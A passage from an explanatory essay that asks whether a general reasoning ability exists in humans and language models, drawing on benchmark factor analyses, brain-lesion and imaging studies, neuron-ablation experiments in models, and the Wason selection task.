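The last period begins with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest when every company took the same approach, training larger models on more text, and weakened when they began to specialise in areas such as long reasoning and tool use.

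Four models are too few to establish that the factor fell to 64 per cent, since replacing one of them could change the figure greatly. With so few models, even random scores would produce a first component that accounts for at least a third of the variance, and usually much more. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for the standard test, which compares the real scores with shuffled ones. Wherever that test was possible, it supported only one factor. The rise has the same problem, since the first period has only three models.

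The drop between the two middle periods has slightly better support. Across all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent, with seven models in each period. Krakauer calls this "real architectural divergence", but seven models are still very few, and the drop could also be due to high scores on the older benchmarks. By 2024 the best models were close to full marks on some of them. When every model scores between 90 and 95 per cent, the remaining differences may be mostly luck or errors in the answer key, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another. The general factor would then weaken even if no company had specialised.

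Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer concluded that models partly trade off improvement in one area against performance in another. However, this method tends to produce negative correlations whether or not there is a trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights, so removing the factor is much like subtracting each model's own average. The five remainders for each model then add up to about zero, so some must be below zero if others are above it. Five equally variable numbers with this constraint have an average correlation of −0.25, very close to Krakauer's −0.24.

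The remaining positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53). This suggests that models differ somewhat in what they are good at, beyond being better or worse overall.

### Why correlations between models mean less

Among children aged four to fourteen, vocabulary correlates strongly with foot size, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because later models are better at nearly everything. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI warns that its own data has this problem, since models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover long periods will show higher correlations.

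Krakauer tried to correct for this by estimating each model's expected score from its release date and analysing only the difference between the actual and expected scores. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After the correction, the share of variance explained by the first component of the five-test set fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still high, so the general factor isn't only an effect of time. But the correction doesn't remove differences between large and small models released on the same day, and these would also make scores rise and fall together.

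AI models' scores on different tests may also correlate because of shared training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has seen more of it will probably know more history, mathematics and code. People can also learn many subjects by reading widely, but they usually differ less in how much they have read than early and late language models do.

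Developers also choose which benchmarks to improve on. A company with a large budget can collect training material for mathematics, programming and science at the same time, and its models' scores on all three will rise. The scores would then correlate because the company had worked on all three subjects, even if progress in one contributed nothing to the others. Human tests have some of the same circularity. Anderson explains that the designers of intelligence tests keep only questions that correlate positively with the rest, and Shalizi complains that psychologists validate new tests by their correlation with old ones. But Shalizi accepts that almost any set of mental tests will correlate positively in people, so the choice of tests doesn't create the pattern.

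A psychologist who tests a random sample of adults can generalise to other adults, but it's not clear what population a sample of AI models represents. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the models in use change quickly. A general factor found in 2024 models is therefore weak evidence about how abilities will correlate in models built by new methods.

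### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI assumes a single dimension when it compares models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, even though few models have taken all the tests. The method resembles comparing two runners who have never met by looking at their times against the same third runner. Where models have taken some of the same benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate how hard each benchmark is, and models get higher scores for doing well on harder ones. An S-shaped curve, called a logistic, links the index to the expected score on each benchmark:

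expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent.
- a is the steepness of the curve, which shows how quickly scores rise with capability.

If a is 0.1, for example, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it about 88 per cent.

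The formula has only one C for each model, so a model that is ahead on one benchmark should be ahead on all of them, apart from noise. It cannot represent a model that is better at law but worse at mathematics than its rivals. The index also does not show that equal gains are equally important. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

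Epoch AI defends the assumption with correlations. In its data, the median correlation is 0.79 between two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between two from different categories. Different benchmarks therefore rank models in roughly the same order, which makes "general capability" a fairly coherent target by the agreement test. But the small gap between the two figures is a problem for anyone who wants to measure reasoning in particular. Kearns argues that if a mathematics benchmark correlates with a history quiz almost as strongly as with another mathematics benchmark, there is little evidence that it measures a separate mathematical ability. The same applies to a benchmark labelled "reasoning".

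### Beyond the first dimension

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for further dimensions in the data behind the index. The first component accounted for only about half of the variance, less than in the studies with fewer benchmarks. The second was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they did well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

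The author suggests two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve many abilities to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

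The difference matters for automation. In the deep world, a company that built an excellent AI mathematician would already have most of what it needed to build a good AI lawyer. In the contingent world, it would have to start again for law, and general capability would keep improving only as long as someone kept paying for each improvement.

The author proposes looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual, and that developers have not trained for, to see whether it follows the general trend. Haznitrama and colleagues have some results of this kind from ten recent models, which they tested on image puzzles in the style of Raven's Matrices, the standard test of fluid reasoning. The models' scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on ordinary benchmarks, whereas in people fluid reasoning is the ability most closely related to *g*.

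The puzzles may have measured how well the models interpret images as much as how well they reason, so this result may be weaker evidence for the contingent world than it looks. Some models described features that were not in the pictures, and models generally did better when the researchers presented the tests as text. People did better with pictures, averaging 81 per cent on the picture puzzles and about 44 per cent on a version made of letters and symbols. When Haznitrama and colleagues combined the puzzles with their tests of spatial memory and of adapting to changed rules, the overall score had a correlation of 0.86 with the ordinary benchmarks. With only ten models, neither correlation is precise enough to distinguish between the two worlds.

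## Evidence from inside brains and inside AI models

Several mechanisms would produce the same correlations between test scores, so researchers have also looked for the mechanisms inside brains and AI models. Neuroscientists scan people's brains while they reason, and test people who have lost part of the brain to a stroke or a tumour. AI researchers can do the equivalent with a language model, and can also choose exactly which part to disable and restore it afterwards.

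### Activity, damage and selective loss

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which show roughly where the brain is most active during a task, but not whether the task depends on that activity. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) point out that scans often show both halves of the brain responding to language, although the effects of brain damage suggest that language depends mainly on the left half.

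Lesions, which are areas of damage, are better evidence of which brain regions a task requires. If people with damage to one region reason badly, while similar people with damage elsewhere reason well, reasoning probably depends on that region. But researchers can't choose where the damage falls, and a stroke often destroys neighbouring regions with different functions. For this reason, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, consider a patient who loses one ability but keeps another more informative than one who loses both.

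If people have a separate reasoning system, someone with damage to it should reason badly about trains, dishwashers and whole numbers alike, but still see, speak and remember facts normally. If the mind has a different reasoning system for each subject, damage should sometimes ruin reasoning about one subject and spare the rest. If reasoning results from memory, attention and language working together, no damage should impair reasoning without also impairing at least one of those.

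### The multiple-demand network

The best-known candidate for a general system is the multiple-demand network, proposed by the neuroscientist John Duncan. It consists of areas of the frontal and parietal lobes (the front and the upper back of the brain) that become active when people hold information in working memory, switch attention, stop themselves from responding, or do many other demanding tasks. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017) suggests that the network's core function may be to focus on whichever part of a complicated task matters at the moment.

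They tested this idea on 36 people, who memorised either two or four rules, each pairing a shape with a picture to look out for. Only one rule applied at a time, so the task at any moment was the same in both conditions. People with lower fluid intelligence still missed more target pictures when they had memorised four rules, and their multiple-demand network responded more weakly to the pictures that mattered. The differences were small, since everyone missed only a few per cent of the targets.

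Focusing on one step at a time is part of what Tredoux thought was missing from Thomson's pool of mental elements. People with frontal damage sometimes lose this kind of control. In a task Anderson describes, patients watch a rapid stream of letters and digits and must report only the letters on one side, switching sides when a cue appears. They often fail to follow the instructions even though they understand and remember them, a problem Duncan calls goal neglect. Yet frontal damage often leaves a patient's IQ unaffected. Duncan argues that this is because intelligence tests measure acquired knowledge as well as fluid reasoning, and only fluid reasoning depends on the frontal lobes.

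Lesion studies support a link between the multiple-demand network and fluid intelligence. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* (MacGregor, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) describes research by Woolgar and colleagues in which the extent of damage to this network predicted how poorly patients did on tests of fluid intelligence. Damage to the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions mostly on the left, didn't predict their scores. Once the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, poor verbal fluency (the ability to produce many words quickly) was predicted by damage to the language network but not by damage to the multiple-demand network. Each network therefore seems to contribute something that the other doesn't.

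*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar link in 32 patients. Scores on a fluid intelligence test correlated at −0.53 with the volume of damage to the multiple-demand network, but only at −0.19 with the total volume of damage, so the location of the damage mattered more than the amount. Nine of the patients had also been in Woolgar's research. Without them, the correlation with multiple-demand damage was −0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variance in scores.

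The multiple-demand network is involved in more than reasoning. In a study of 19 people with brain lesions, MacGregor and colleagues found that those with more damage to this network needed a clearer recording to make out half the words in distorted speech. That task is demanding, but few people would call it reasoning. In this respect the network is less like a faculty of reason than like the executive attention processes in Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, which many kinds of task draw on.

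### Damage to the right frontal lobe

A research group at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London has tested many more patients and doubts that the whole multiple-demand network is necessary. Cipolotti and colleagues gave 12 puzzles from Raven's matrices to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues then gave two new tests to 247 patients and 81 healthy people (*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, 2025).

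In the analogy test, participants see a set of coloured numbers and choose which of two other sets follows the same abstract rule. For instance, the numbers might get steadily larger in one set while the colours get darker in the matching set. The deduction test asks whether a conclusion follows from two statements. If Lucy is braver than Samantha, and Samantha is braver than Rebecca, then Lucy must be braver than Rebecca. Other questions don't give enough information to decide. If Chris gets better grades than both Helen and Dorothy, it doesn't follow that Helen gets better grades than Dorothy.

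| Test (average percentage correct) | Healthy people | Damage outside the frontal lobes | Left frontal damage | Right frontal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 72 | 67 | 64 | 54 |
| Analogies | 79 | 77 | 73 | 63 |
| Deductions | 83 | 79 | 76 | 68 |

Patients with frontal lobe damage did worse than healthy people on all three tests, while patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did not do significantly worse on any of them. Among the frontal patients, those with damage on the right did significantly worse than those with damage on the left on the matrices and the analogies. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the analogies and deductions, and right frontal patients beat that score by roughly half as much as healthy people did.

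The evidence from deduction is weaker. The frontal, posterior and healthy groups differed significantly (F(2,142) = 7.73, p < 0.001), but the frontal patients did not do significantly worse than the posterior patients. Right frontal patients did significantly worse than left frontal patients only on the indeterminate questions (48 per cent against 66 per cent), and there were only six of those.

Mole and colleagues also mapped where brain damage was associated with low scores. For all three tests, these areas were mainly in the right frontal lobe, although their exact positions differed. We would expect this if a single system handled analogies, deductions and matrix puzzles.

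It is harder to tell how selective the loss was. The patients in Cipolotti and colleagues' study scored normally on perception and object naming, but this was partly because the researchers had excluded anyone with serious problems in either. Mole and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that patients with left frontal damage did worse than those with right frontal damage on verbal fluency and the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colours of words. The right frontal patients were therefore not simply worse at everything difficult.

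Mole and colleagues suggest that the right frontal lobe helps people keep several unfamiliar pieces of information in mind at once. In the question about Chris, for example, a solver has to consider both possible orders of Helen and Dorothy. If they are right, the region supports one ability that many reasoning problems require, while other parts of the brain may handle much of the rest of the reasoning.

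Cipolotti and colleagues also directly tested whether damage to the multiple-demand network lowered scores on Raven's matrices. Patients with such damage did no worse than patients without it, and the extent of the damage did not predict their scores. However, only 23 of the 176 patients in this analysis had no damage to the network. The study also measured extent as the share of a patient's lesion that fell within the network, not the volume of the network destroyed. A small lesion wholly inside the network therefore counts as more extensive than a much larger one half inside it, even though the larger one destroys more of the network. Smith and colleagues measured the volume destroyed, which may be one reason they found a relationship.

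The two sides agree on quite a lot. Cipolotti and colleagues say their results do not rule out Duncan's theory, and in their study damage to one part of the multiple-demand network, in the right frontal lobe, did predict scores. They disagree mainly about whether other parts of the network, especially in the parietal lobes, are also necessary. Woolgar and colleagues found a strong relationship between multiple-demand damage and fluid intelligence in patients with parietal lesions, but from only nine patients, while Cipolotti and colleagues found almost no relationship in 20.

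### Reasoning without language

Carruthers proposed that people combine information from specialised systems by putting it into sentences. If so, losing language should make at least some kinds of reasoning difficult. Kean and colleagues tested this view by scanning the brains of healthy adults and studying two patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

The healthy participants did three kinds of task. In the induction task, they saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and worked out the rule. In the matrix task, they looked for the pattern that broke a rule. In the deduction task, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Kean and colleagues compared a harder and an easier version of each task to isolate the extra reasoning. The language network did not respond significantly more to the harder matrix or deduction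 problems. It responded slightly more when participants worked out a rule than when they applied one, but the difference in its response between reading sentences and reading made-up words was more than four times as large.

The two patients had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and scored at or near chance on tests of grammar. They had trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". But one found 19 of 25 rules in the induction task and the other found 39 of 40, which is within the normal range. On a matrix test they scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

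Two patients are enough to show that an adult can solve such problems with very little grammar, but not that people could learn to reason without ever having had language. Carruthers could reply that problems about number lists and shapes don't require combining information about different subjects, which is what he thinks language is for. A stronger test of his proposal would be to give such patients problems that mix people, places and objects.

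The language and multiple-demand networks also seem to do different jobs during reading. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) scanned 52 people as they read sentences and lists of made-up words under various instructions. The language network responded strongly to sentences whatever the instructions. The multiple-demand network responded to both sentences and made-up words when participants had a task to do. The researchers could tell what people were reading better from activity in the language network, and what task they were doing better from activity in the multiple-demand network.

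### Kinds of reasoning that come apart

Kean and colleagues' results also count against the idea that a single network does all reasoning. The multiple-demand network responded more to the harder versions of the induction and matrix tasks, but not to the harder deductions, such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." Several other frontal and parietal areas responded to the harder deductions instead. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* likewise describes a group of frontal areas for abstract reasoning, distinct from the multiple-demand network.

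Comparing hard and easy problems cancels out whatever both require, so it would miss the multiple-demand network's role if the network helped equally with easy and hard deductions. Monti et al. (2009) instead compared making inferences with judging whether sentences were grammatical. Two frontal areas responded only to logical inference, but a wider set of frontal and parietal "support" areas responded to both logical and linguistic inference. Kean and colleagues think the linguistic task also required general mental effort, which makes it hard to say what the shared areas were doing. A general network might therefore support deduction while more specialised areas carry it out.

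This may be compatible with Mole and colleagues' finding that deduction and Raven's matrices depend on similar brain areas. Mole and colleagues tested deductions about orderings, such as who is braver than whom, while Kean and colleagues tested deductions involving "if" and "not". Some neuroscientists had already suggested that these kinds of deduction depend on different parts of the brain. If so, even deduction relies on more than one mechanism.

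Everyday reasoning about causes may be more specialised still. Hauptman and Bedny (2025), in *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*, scanned 20 adults as they read pairs of sentences. Some pairs described an illness and its cause, such as a man who sat near people sneezing on the subway and then had COVID. Others described a mechanical cause and its result, such as dropping a phone and breaking it, and the rest described unconnected events. Inferences about illness engaged a part of the precuneus that responds to people and animals, while inferences about broken objects engaged an area that responds to places. No area responded more to both kinds of causal story than to the unconnected sentences. The network for logical reasoning responded, if anything, slightly more when the events were unconnected.

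This study shows that people can make some inferences without extra work from a general reasoning network. But most people know that sneezing passengers can spread COVID, so readers may have only recalled the connection. Hauptman and Bedny think general systems may become involved when people deliberately search for a cause, as a doctor does when working back from symptoms. If so, the brain might use specialised knowledge for familiar problems and a general network for unfamiliar ones, much as DENDRAL combined specialised and general methods.

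Smith and colleagues tested patients with brain lesions on practical tasks. In one, patients had nine minutes to divide among three hotel jobs, such as sorting bills and invoices, none of which they could finish in that time. The ideal was three minutes on each. Patients missed this ideal by a total of 335 seconds on average, compared with 158 seconds for healthy people. They also did worse at choosing sensible responses to everyday situations. Neither differences in fluid intelligence nor damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for either impairment. The worst-affected patients had lesions in many places, and patients who did badly on one practical task did not usually do badly on the others.

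Smith and colleagues conclude that complex tasks combine so many abilities that damage almost anywhere in the brain can disrupt them. The study had only 32 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of damage to the multiple-demand network, and several of the correlations were in the expected direction. But if people can lose the ability to organise a few minutes of work for reasons that a fluid intelligence test doesn't detect, a high score on a reasoning test may be weak evidence that an AI system can manage the long projects involved in a job such as research.

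### Finding and disabling units in language models

A language model contains many simple units, or artificial neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Researchers can disable, or ablate, a unit by setting its activation to zero or replacing it with another value. They can then give the model the same questions again to test what the unit contributed.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from neuroscience called a localiser. Neuroscientists use it to find the brain's language network by looking for areas that respond more to, for example, sentences than made-up words. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) explains that AlKhamissi and colleagues found language units in models this way, and that disabling these units significantly impaired performance on language tasks. They also tried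 localisers designed for the multiple-demand network and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think or feel. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), the results for reasoning were mixed.

Such experiments need a control, since disabling enough units of any kind will damage a model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5 per cent of units most involved in grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test by 5.3 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for randomly chosen units. When the researchers disabled 5 per cent of units, the drops were 15.2 and 12.7 per cent, so the result showed much less about which units mattered for grammar.

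The results also depend on how researchers disable units. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises setting activations to zero, because this can put a model into a state unlike any it normally enters. If a few of the chosen units usually have extreme activations, zeroing them could damage everything the model does. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have disabled unusual units rather than a language network.

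*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) compares theory-of-mind units with the least active units in 20 language models. It concludes that theory of mind shares some units with pragmatic reasoning, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. This suggests the units serve more than one narrow task. But the least active units are probably a weaker control than random ones, because a model is unlikely to depend much on units it hardly uses.

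### Separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues ran a much broader study, with 46 tasks and six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

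To estimate how much each neuron mattered, the researchers multiplied two quantities:

score = (activation on the original problem − activation on the altered problem) × effect of the neuron's activation on the answer

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the original problem and 1 on the altered one, and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for the right answer by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron whose activation changes but doesn't affect the answer scores zero.

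Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. On average, these sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. They then replaced these neurons' activations with their values from the altered problem and tested the model on the other tasks.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Number of tasks | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
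|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average drop was 25.9 per cent within a domain and 2.5 per cent between domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, that average would be about 19 per cent, still far more than the between-domain drop.

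The comparison between domains is a strong control. Disabling neurons that matter for arithmetic does almost no harm to grammar, even though the researchers disabled as many of them as they did grammar neurons, and chose both sets for their importance to a task. The result held in all six models, with different numbers of disabled neurons, and whether the researchers set the activations to zero or to their average.

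Tasks in the same domain might share neurons only because they share vocabulary, since social problems mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. To test this, Han and colleagues examined GPT-2, an older model that could not solve the reasoning problems. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that shared vocabulary does not explain the pattern in the newer models. GPT-2 differs from those models in many ways, so this comparison is not decisive, but direct checks of how similar the wording was supported the same conclusion.

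Han and colleagues call this organisation "modular" and compare it with the brain. They mean that different tasks depend on different neurons, not that the parts are encapsulated in Fodor's sense. They expected logic to group with arithmetic and code because they assumed that all three use the multiple-demand network in people, and the models' neurons largely grouped that way. But Kean and colleagues found that one kind of logical deduction does not engage that network in the way other reasoning does. If both results are correct, logic and arithmetic are closer together in these models than in the human brain.

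The method could also miss a shared reasoning mechanism. A neuron that did the same job in 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, such as keeping track of the goal, would have the same activation on both and score zero. Comparing hard and easy deductions in a brain scan has the same drawback. Some pairs changed the operation rather than a number, which would reveal neurons that represent the operation but not neurons that did the same job on every problem. Han and colleagues also left out the model's attention mechanism, which carries information from one token to another and might serve every kind of reasoning.

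### Whether broad ability needs a shared reasoner

On average, the six models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of the problems in each of the four domains. They used largely different neurons for each domain, so if they have no shared reasoning system, problems of this kind don't seem to require one. A person with several specialised reasoning systems could likewise do well in many subjects.

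Separate parts may even be an advantage. Han and colleagues suggest that the specialised neurons they found in language models prevent interference. If the same neurons handled arithmetic and social reasoning, improving one skill could damage the other. LeCun and his colleagues similarly argued that tasks can compete for a learner's limited capacity. Brains may also have specialised regions partly because activating only a small fraction of neurons at a time uses less energy. Energy cannot explain the specialisation in language models, because nothing in their training penalises them for using many neurons.

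Some developers deliberately build separation into a model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, rather like the "big switch" that Feigenbaum and colleagues discussed. Developers mostly use this design to save computation. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study by AlKhamissi's group, which gave the subnetworks specialities modelled on brain networks and found that the model reasoned as well as before. The router still has to handle every subject, though it does not solve the problems itself.

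Solving separate problems that each need a different kind of reasoning is easier than combining those kinds of reasoning in one problem. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting the end of a detective novel, which may require deducing who could have committed the crime, working out the suspects' motives and judging whether a bullet could have come through a window. AI researchers have to combine kinds of reasoning in a similar way over weeks of work. Each of the 46 tasks tested mainly one kind, and the models had to give the answer as the next token, without working through intermediate steps. If language models have a shared system that selects and combines their specialised abilities, researchers are more likely to find it by disabling parts of a reasoning model during long tasks that require several kinds of reasoning.

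## Experiments that change a problem's content but not its logic

Psychologists can also look for a general reasoner by giving people two problems with the same logical form but different subject matter. Modus ponens is valid for any P and Q, so a system that reasoned purely by such rules should do equally well on a problem about beer and one about letters and numbers. But people's success depends heavily on the subject. Either people don't reason purely by general rules, or something that comes before the reasoning, such as understanding the question, varies with the subject.

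### Wason's four cards

The best-known experiment of this kind is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. The participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. In a 1982 version by Richard Griggs and James Cox, the participant plays a police officer enforcing a minimum drinking age, which is 19 in the example below. Each card shows a customer's drink on one side and age on the other.

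| Abstract version | Drinking-age version | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beer | Yes, because an odd number or an age below 19 would break the rule |
| K | Coke | No, because the rule doesn't cover consonants or Coke |
| 4 | 24 | No, because nothing on the other side could break the rule |
| 7 | 16 | Yes, because a vowel or a beer would break the rule |

*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students Wason tested gave the right answer. Almost half chose cards A and 4, and a third chose only A. The magazine Nautilus reports that 75 per cent got the drinking-age version right.

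The difference holds up in the combined results of 228 experiments, reported in *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017). Among the four most common answers, the correct one made up 19 per cent of responses for abstract rules, 29 per cent for everyday rules (such as one about destinations and means of transport), and 64 per cent for deontic rules, which state what people must or may do. The true success rates are lower, because these figures leave out the rarer wrong answers.

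However, the two versions also set different tasks. In the abstract version, participants test whether a rule is true, while in the drinking-age version they take the rule for granted and look for people who might be breaking it. This difference may explain part of the gap in performance.

### Detecting cheats, or applying learned rules

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) asked people to look for violations in every version, which removes that difference. She proposed that natural selection has given people a specialised procedure for detecting cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. This procedure would apply to an underage drinker but not to a card with a vowel and an odd number.

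To rule out familiarity as the cause, Cosmides invented foreign cultures with strange rules. In one story, cassava root is a privilege, and any man who eats it must have a tattoo on his face. When a rule of this kind was presented as a social law, 75 per cent of 24 Harvard students correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. When a different story presented the same sort of rule as a description of who eats what, only 21 per cent were right. On a familiar rule about transport, 46 per cent were right, fewer than on the unfamiliar social law.

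She then reversed the rule: any man with a tattoo eats cassava root. Logically, students should now have checked the tattooed man and the man not eating cassava, but only one in 24 did. Two-thirds still chose the possible cheats, the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, although neither could break the rule as worded. The stories had therefore not simply made students more logical.

This is the experiment's best evidence for a cheat-detecting procedure, but students may instead have read the reversed sentence as a clumsy statement of the law in the story. Students who read it that way and then reasoned by general logic would choose the same two cards.

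Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people use "pragmatic reasoning schemas", which are sets of rules they have learned from experience for common kinds of situation. The permission schema, for example, applies whenever someone must meet a condition before doing something. One of its rules is that anyone who has not met the condition must not act, which directs attention to the card people usually miss. Cheng and Holyoak tested a rule with almost no content, that anyone taking "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". Cosmides reports that 61 per cent of people chose correctly, compared with 19 per cent for a rule about letters and numbers. She objects that the permission problem, unlike the other, stated its rule twice and included a context.

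People also do well with some rules that involve no exchange, such as the rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. A cheat detector should not respond to this rule, because spilled blood is not a benefit that anyone could take without giving something in return. A defender of modules could add another one for avoiding danger, but the theory would explain less with each module added. In a study of 112 people by Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues, general intelligence predicted success on social and other familiar versions of the task even better than on arbitrary ones. This is another difficulty for Cosmides, because the result would be surprising if a specialised procedure produced most of the correct answers.

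Cheng and Holyoak's theory fits better with a general capacity, but in their theory the general part is how people learn. Feigenbaum and colleagues reached a similar view from their work on DENDRAL.

### Relevance and useful evidence

Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, argue that the task is a bad way to study reasoning. They think people choose the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the rule, and hardly reason about them. If so, researchers should be able to make the task easy without mentioning any duty or exchange.

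In one experiment, the prince of an imaginary country boasts that his free-market policies have left no serious social problems and that everyone of working age has a job. The obvious way to challenge him is to find an unemployed person, and 70 per cent of participants chose the right cards. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25 per cent did. People care little whether a few pensioners are still working, and there is no everyday word for those who are.

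Sperber and Girotto also describe an experiment that changed only the context of a rule, which was that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent of people made the correct choice. When the story said that the rule no longer applied, and asked whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15 per cent chose correctly. Most picked the travellers who might have obeyed. So wording a rule as a duty is not enough to make people choose correctly.

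These results count against both a cheat detector and learned schemas as complete explanations. They count less against a general reasoner, because people might reason by general rules but apply them only to the possibilities they notice. Sperber and Girotto themselves attribute the choices to a specialised module for understanding what speakers mean.

Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, defend the usual "wrong" answer. They think people approach the task as a scientist would, by looking for the evidence likely to be most informative. For example, to test the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick, an investigator could question someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well.

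They measure uncertainty in bits, as −Σ P log₂ P over the possible hypotheses, and the value of a question as the amount by which it should reduce that uncertainty. Suppose one person in ten eats tripe, one in ten of the others feels sick anyway, and the investigator thinks it equally likely that tripe always causes sickness and that the two are unrelated. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Under these assumptions, Oaksford and Chater's formulas give:

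| Person questioned | Card in Wason's task | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 bits |
| Feels sick | 4 | 0.16 bits |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 bits |
| Has not eaten tripe | K | 0 bits |

The person who feels well could refute the hypothesis, but has only a 5 per cent chance of having eaten tripe. The person who feels sick has a 31 per cent chance of having eaten it, and finding that they had would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 84 per cent. The order of the table matches how often people choose the cards. This order depends on tripe-eating and sickness both being rare, which Oaksford and Chater think is typical of the causes and effects people want to learn about.

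If they are right, people who fail the abstract task are still reasoning generally, because they are applying a sensible method that works for any subject. But Wason's rule concerned only the four cards on the table, and turning over the 4 is pointless for those cards. People would therefore have to be applying a good method to a different question from the one Wason asked.

Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the task and call this number "embarrassing for cognitive science". They found that people do not choose each card independently of the others, which rules out several theories. They favour one in which people start with the cards that match the rule and look for counterexamples only if they gain more insight into the problem. (One of them, Philip Johnson-Laird, had proposed an early version of it with Wason in 1970.)

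### Belief bias and dual-process theory

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. The premises "All students read" and "Some people who read also write essays" don't imply that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People still often call this syllogism valid. They are much less likely to accept one of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. This tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is called belief bias. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

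Belief bias and the selection task were among the main reasons psychologists developed dual-process theory. The theory divides thinking into a fast, intuitive process, often called System 1, and a slower, deliberate one, System 2. System 1 responds to a problem's content, and System 2 can override it by working through the logic. System 2 would then be a good candidate for a general reasoning system, since it could work on any subject.

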